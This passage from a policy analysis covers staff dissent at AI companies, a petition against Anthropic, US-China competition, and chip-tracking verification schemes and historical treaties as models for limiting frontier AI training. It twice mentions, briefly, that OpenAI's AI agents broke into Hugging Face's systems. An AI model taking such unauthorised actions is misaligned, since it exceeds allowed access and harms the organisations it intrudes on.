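But Amodei gave other reasons for his change of mind, mainly the acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face incident. Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026). Coxon probably did more to draw public attention than to change executives' minds.

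Robinson's resignation also owed much of its impact to people who stayed. Researchers had quit AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time Hubinger and Marks publicly confirmed some of his claims while still working for Anthropic. Robinson wrote that announcing a resignation had become "something of a cliché", so later ones may attract less notice.

### Staff who stay and object

Employees can oppose their company's plans without leaving. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin argues that staff who object loudly, and sometimes quit in public, have achieved a lot with modest effort. He says this is because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and because executives fear that staff who come to see their employer as the villain will be hard to keep or replace.

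In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, hundreds of employees at its rivals Google and OpenAI signed an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their own leaders to refuse to let the military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that another would give in, which could work only if none of the companies knew where the others stood. They were treating the dispute as an assurance game, in which companies hold firm if they trust their rivals to do so.

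OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon anyway. Pressure from staff may have made it harder for Altman to abandon the two red lines openly, but the deal gave the government the alternative supplier that the letter's signatories had hoped to deny it. The letter showed the companies what their rivals' employees thought, but executives still decided whether to make a deal.

In September, some current employees of AI companies endorsed Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. One was Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. He thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and said that "we shouldn’t be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software for Google DeepMind, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

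The bill had not left committee by early December, and no legislator is known to have changed sides because of these endorsements. But the endorsements make it harder to dismiss the bill's supporters as people who don't understand the technology, and they show that someone can work at a frontier developer and still press for the strictest limit on it.

Employees take a greater risk if they support such claims with internal evidence. OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Former employees are freer to speak, but what they know goes out of date quickly.

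### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it, and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

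At least 80 prominent people had signed by that day, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The first signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and the leaders of MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also signed, although it was OpenAI's agents that had broken into his company. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed too. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories disagreed on almost everything but all saw the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

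The evidence for the three main charges is uneven:

- **Racing.** Anthropic's filing for investors described a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps to build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. This is strong evidence that the company profits from the process it warns about.
- **Weakened pledges.** Anthropic did drop its promise to pause, but it announced the change openly. The word "quietly" better fits its earlier failure to define its ASL-4 safeguards on time.
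- **Lobbying.** Anthropic supported California's SB 53, but the federal bill it circulated in private would have made it very hard to stop a dangerous model. By Wiblin's account, officials who had won a stop order in court would have had to prove the whole case again every 45 days to keep it in force.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment for *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). At the stock market launch the next day, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. He did not address the charges, and his promise is another voluntary commitment. The shares rose more than 34% that day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, so investors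 seemed untroubled.

The signatories wrote that they singled out Anthropic because it is the only developer that presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation to gain money and influence. Legislators who believe one responsible company can keep AI safe have less reason to pass a law, so advocates of binding limits have good reason to challenge that belief. Anthropic is also more likely than most developers to respond, because it recruits people who care about safety.

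But Alexander's old objection applies here. The criticism could increase the danger if it drives careful researchers or customers from Anthropic to a less careful rival. Opponents of regulation can also use it. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* used the statement to portray safety advocates as two factions that both want power over everyone else.

The larger weakness is that the signatories did not ask for a law. They agreed that people should reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", but someone could do that by buying from OpenAI or by building a competitor. That is why Verdon could sign, and his signature does not strengthen the case for a licence or a pause. If the signatories had demanded that every developer support a particular bill, they would have lost the accelerationists, but legislators would have known what the remaining signatories wanted them to do.

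## Can limits hold between rival states?

A US law would not stop dangerous training runs in China, even if it stopped every one in the United States. Trump cites competition with China when he refuses a slowdown, and Amodei, who wants one, also fears that an authoritarian state will get ahead. Their objection combines three claims: that the American lead is too small to allow a slowdown for safety, that China would continue if the United States slowed down, and that neither country could check what the other was doing. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

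### How large is the American lead?

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A year later, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), the best Chinese models are still some months behind the strongest American ones, though they are often cheaper and by some measures just as capable. Outsiders can compare only the models they can use, so the true gap could be wider if American developers are holding back stronger models, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or narrower if Chinese developers are doing the same.

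Suppose American developers are six months ahead of China, and China keeps going at full speed. If the Americans stop completely, their lead lasts six months, and if they go at half speed, it lasts a year. Either way, they will have delayed their own progress by a total of six months, the length of the lead, when China catches up.

Some limits would fit within that lead. Lifland estimates that the waiting period Amodei proposes would use up about two months of it. Audits and incident reports would use up very little. A ban that lasts until researchers know how to control superintelligence could take decades, so its supporters need China to join. The China objection is therefore much stronger against a long ban than against most of the bills in Congress.

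This calculation treats Chinese progress as independent of American progress. But Chinese developers learn from American research and from the outputs of American models, so an American slowdown might slow them too.

Amodei hopes to slow AI development without giving up the lead, partly by restricting China's computing power. His September essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). These measures could give American developers more time, but they also make it harder to persuade China to slow down.

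### Would China race on?

China's government reacted to the essay within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", a phrase that Alberto attributed to Xi, and said it was full of provisions for containing China. Both were objecting to a plan that would slow everyone down while keeping China behind, so their reaction doesn't show how Beijing would answer an offer on equal terms.

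Chinese officials also say that AI is dangerous, but they don't always mean the same danger as Western campaigners. In an essay published the day after Amodei's, the security official Chen Yixin warned that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political system, ideology and critical infrastructure, The Korea Times reports. A government with that fear might want limits on everyone or better AI of its own.

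Xi came closer to Amodei's concerns at the White House on 24 September, when he said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). None of these statements includes an offer to cap Chinese training.

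Some analysts doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. The Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng argues in his essay *China's AI Strategy* that Americans are chasing a moment when machines surpass humans, while China concentrates on specialised systems that earn money. Rebecca Arcesati of the German research institute MERICS, who introduces the translation, agrees that China's leaders have so far seemed more pragmatic. But Alibaba has since announced its plan to reach superintelligence, and China's government could change course if it thought a rival was close to a decisive advantage.

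The Chinese government could probably make its companies obey a limit. Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to pass a security assessment and register with a regulator before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public, largely so that the state can control political content. But the United States would still need to know whether the Chinese government itself was obeying the limit.

Neither the US nor China is known to have offered the other a mutual cap on training, so the claim that China would refuse one is a guess. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, equal rivals can sustain a joint pause if both think losing control of AI would be bad enough. On that model, whether China would join a pause depends more on how dangerous it thinks AI is than on its view of Amodei.

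### How could each side check the other?

Few companies can make the specialised chips that frontier training needs. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. China is building its own supply chain, but a secret one would be hard to create. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a study from MIRI, therefore recommend tracking chips rather than hoping to spot secret data centres. The checks would work roughly as follows:

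1. Each government declares its AI chips, with their serial numbers and locations.
2. Inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras and seals so that nobody can move them unnoticed.
3. Other inspectors watch the chip factories and follow each new chip to a declared data centre.
4. Data centres record what their chips do, and inspectors test the records.
5. Intelligence agencies, surprise inspections and whistleblowers look for anything that nobody declared.

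Large data centres are hard to hide. One with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 130 megawatts. Satellites can detect its heat, and analysts can look for its demand on the power grid. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 of these chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be very hard to find. A determined state could also generate the power in secret, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough for 100,000 chips.

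Smuggling would make a count of chips less reliable. In November 2026, Nvidia was under scrutiny over alleged smuggling of its best chips, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Enforcing an agreement would mean finding chips that had already disappeared as well as tracking new ones.

It is harder to know what a declared chip is doing. Each data centre could save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the training data. Inspectors would then repeat small parts of the training in a separate data centre that both sides trust. If they got the same results, they could accept that the chips did the declared work. They would then add up all the confirmed work and check that too little chip time remains for a secret training run.

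Stricter limits on training runs are much harder to check by accounting for chips' time, because a forbidden run can be finished sooner. With efficient software, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in less than three hours, or 0.03% of a year. If a treaty banned training runs above that size, inspectors at such a site would have to account for more than 99.97% of the chips' time over the year. With a limit of 10^26 operations, a forbidden run would take about 12 days, and inspectors could leave up to 3% of the time unexplained.

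Inspectors could instead make forbidden training physically difficult. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange a lot of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly within the group but give each group only a slow connection to the outside. The groups could still serve customers, but they could not efficiently train one large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to a company's code. This method would become less effective as researchers found ways to train models over slow connections.

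A secret project also needs skilled people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, so governments could interview many of them and notice if a group of experts disappeared from public work. The treaty they propose would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and offer asylum to them and their families, though an engineer in a secret military programme would still take an enormous risk by speaking.

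### How ready are these tools?

Scher and Thiergart rate how feasible each tool is and how long it would take to design and introduce. A "high" rating means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year, although introducing the tool could take longer.

| Tool | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
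| Satellites, informants and financial tracing | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspection of chip factories | High | Under 1 year |
| Checks on everything that enters or leaves a data centre | High | Under 2 years |
| Locating chips by how fast they answer a signal | High | 2–4 years |
| Repeating samples of declared training | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |
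| Chips that can run models but not train them | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Tamper-resistant device that enforces rules on each chip | Medium | 2–5 years |

All these ratings assume that governments want the tools as badly as the United States wanted security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A register of chips, for example, is technically easy to set up but achieves little if a government refuses to let inspectors see the chips. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

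Physical access and verification technology can partly replace each other. Foreign inspectors who are allowed into a country's data centres can start with cameras and serial numbers. If the government keeps them out, the other side has to trust devices that engineers have not finished developing. The rivals who distrust each other most therefore need either the most intrusive inspections or the longest wait for those devices to be ready.

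Engineers could also build limits into the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would stop after a set number of operations, or that would need a new licence from a regulator to keep working. Such chips would prevent violations as well as reveal them. But a government would hesitate to fill its data centres with chips that a rival might be able to switch off, and most existing chips lack these features.

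### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues shows how much a full ban might require. It aims to prevent superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people use existing models. Training would face these rules:

- Below 10^22 operations, anyone could train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training in writing, and developers could use only methods from an approved list.
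- Above 10^24, training would be illegal.
- For a model that already existed, the limit on further training would be 10^23.

The ban would start far below today's frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is a hundred times higher than the treaty's. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms will make small training runs more powerful.

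Under the treaty, states would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored sites. An owner with 16 H100s could reach the lower threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms and chips.

The United States and China would form the initial governing council, each with a veto. Other countries could join the treaty and eventually the council. If a state broke the rules, members would begin with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large groups of chips and could still be attacked if it began to develop superintelligence.

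A serious flaw in this draft is that surprise inspections would need the whole council's agreement, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model for these inspections, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council votes to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

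The threat of force is also least believable against the countries that matter most. Scher and colleagues cite attacks on Iraq and Iran as precedents, but neither had nuclear weapons. An American strike on a Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, so the treaty would depend on both countries continuing to see superintelligence as a danger to themselves.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They concede that it would mean giving up the American lead and some of AI's benefits, imposing costs on industry, risking leaks of secret information and giving governments tools they could abuse. They therefore suggest beginning with transparency and measures to build trust. An American law that required incident reports and a register of large training runs would help with those steps, whatever China did.

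### Four earlier treaties

States have limited dangerous technologies before, with very different results.

| Treaty | Did the strongest actors join? | How could others check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The United States, Soviet Union and Britain did; France and China did not | Each country's own sensors and aircraft | The three moved their nuclear tests underground |
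| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The United States, Soviet Union and Britain did | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | The main producers did, and later every UN member | Reports on production and trade | Countries ended nearly all production of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer most |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | The United States, Russia and China did not | Members' reports and campaigners' monitoring | Members destroyed tens of millions of mines, but Russia kept using them |

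Campaigners helped bring about the test ban by treating nuclear tests as a threat to health. Scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected baby teeth and found that they contained radioactive strontium from the tests. In November 1961, about 50,000 American women joined a one-day protest called Women Strike for Peace. The Cuban missile crisis a year later gave President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev a more urgent reason to cooperate.

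Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but the Soviets offered at most three inspections of suspicious tremors a year and the Americans wanted seven. They settled for a treaty banning only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory. The treaty reduced fallout but did not stop weapons development, and the United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 tests after signing. A similar AI treaty might ban only the largest training runs and leave research on algorithms unrestricted. Even that would be harder to check than the test ban, because a training run produces no fallout that other countries can detect.

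The Biological Weapons Convention began with the United States acting alone, when President Richard Nixon ended its germ weapons programme in 1969, three years before the treaty. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and other scientists had urged the government to give up these weapons, which they thought would mostly help weaker states threaten stronger ones. Giving them up was fairly easy because the United States had nuclear weapons and its generals saw little military use for germs.

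The Soviet Union signed as well, then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

The Soviet germ weapons programme is the strongest precedent for the fear that a rival would sign a treaty and cheat, and it also supports offering asylum to whistleblowers. Frontier data centres are harder to hide than germ laboratories, which can look like ordinary vaccine plants, because each data centre uses as much electricity as a city. Secret research on better algorithms would be much easier to hide, as the Soviet programme was, since a small team could do it with ordinary computers. Governments also have more reason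 to cheat on AI limits, because they expect far more military and economic value from AI than they did from germs.

Supporters of the Montreal Protocol had to win over a powerful industry. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making them if science proved the danger, then spent years disputing the evidence. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and in 1984 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the government to force further action. American producers began to fear they would face stricter rules than their European competitors.

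DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs in 1986, a year after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol at first required wealthy countries to cut their use of CFCs only by half. In early March 1988 DuPont was still refusing to stop making them, but about three weeks later, after a new scientific report, it agreed to phase them out. In 1990 governments amended the treaty to require a complete phase-out. Restrictions on trade with non-members and money for poorer countries helped persuade China and India to join.

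This is the most encouraging of the four cases for campaigners. Domestic pressure made an international rule more attractive to industry, and a modest treaty became a strict one within three years. Amodei's wish for rules that cover all his competitors resembles DuPont's position in 1986. But DuPont earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and could sell the chemicals that replaced them. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on AI for almost all their income, and a company that must stop improving its models has no obvious substitute to sell.

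The campaign to ban landmines got its treaty without waiting for the great powers to agree. A coalition of charities, formed in 1992, publicised the injuries that mines caused to civilians long after wars had ended. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the United Nations forum where any country could block a deal, and 122 states signed in December 1997. The treaty made mines less acceptable even to some states that did not join, and the legal trade in them almost ended.

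A treaty among willing countries would do much less about AI than the landmine treaty did about mines, because American and Chinese companies train nearly all frontier models. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could use their place in the supply chain to make chips harder to get, but they would be reluctant to defy Washington. The landmine treaty also weakened when some members felt threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025 that they would leave, after Russia had used mines extensively in Ukraine.

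### Diplomacy in 2026

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected international efforts to regulate AI and would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution. Sanders urged him to negotiate a pause with Xi, as Ronald Reagan had negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev over nuclear arms.

The next day, Altman and Amodei asked the UN Security Council for international rules. Altman wanted common standards for measuring AI's abilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents and secure channels between governments. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to Scripps News. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already outlaws these weapons, so countries could easily sign such a ban, but compliance would be as hard to verify as it is under that treaty.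 Neither asked the council for an international cap on training. Bengio told the council not to accept companies' claims that they are trapped in a race.

Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit that week to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. But the channel helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

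The public statements about the channel also leave out important details. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks what counts as an incident and who will be at each end of the line. The two governments don't use the same name for the subject. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the White House now calls all AI "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry says only that it respects the American wording. Before negotiating a ban on superintelligence, the two governments would have to agree on what the word means.

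The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump repeated his opposition to global rules, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That agreement is close to Anthropic's condition on autonomous weapons in its dispute with the Pentagon. Neither leader is known to have accepted any way of verifying the agreement.

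Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thinks Trump is willing to talk partly because Trump is confident in the American lead. If Chan is right, a shrinking lead could make Trump less willing to negotiate, just when an American slowdown would depend most on China's cooperation. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

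Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to reach an agreement called the Manchester Compact. In a speech on 30 November, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Andy Burnham said the compact should cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could reach the countries that matter most, but any member can refuse to sign. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. British companies and regulators could therefore wait a long time for binding rules if Trump keeps to the position he took at the UN.
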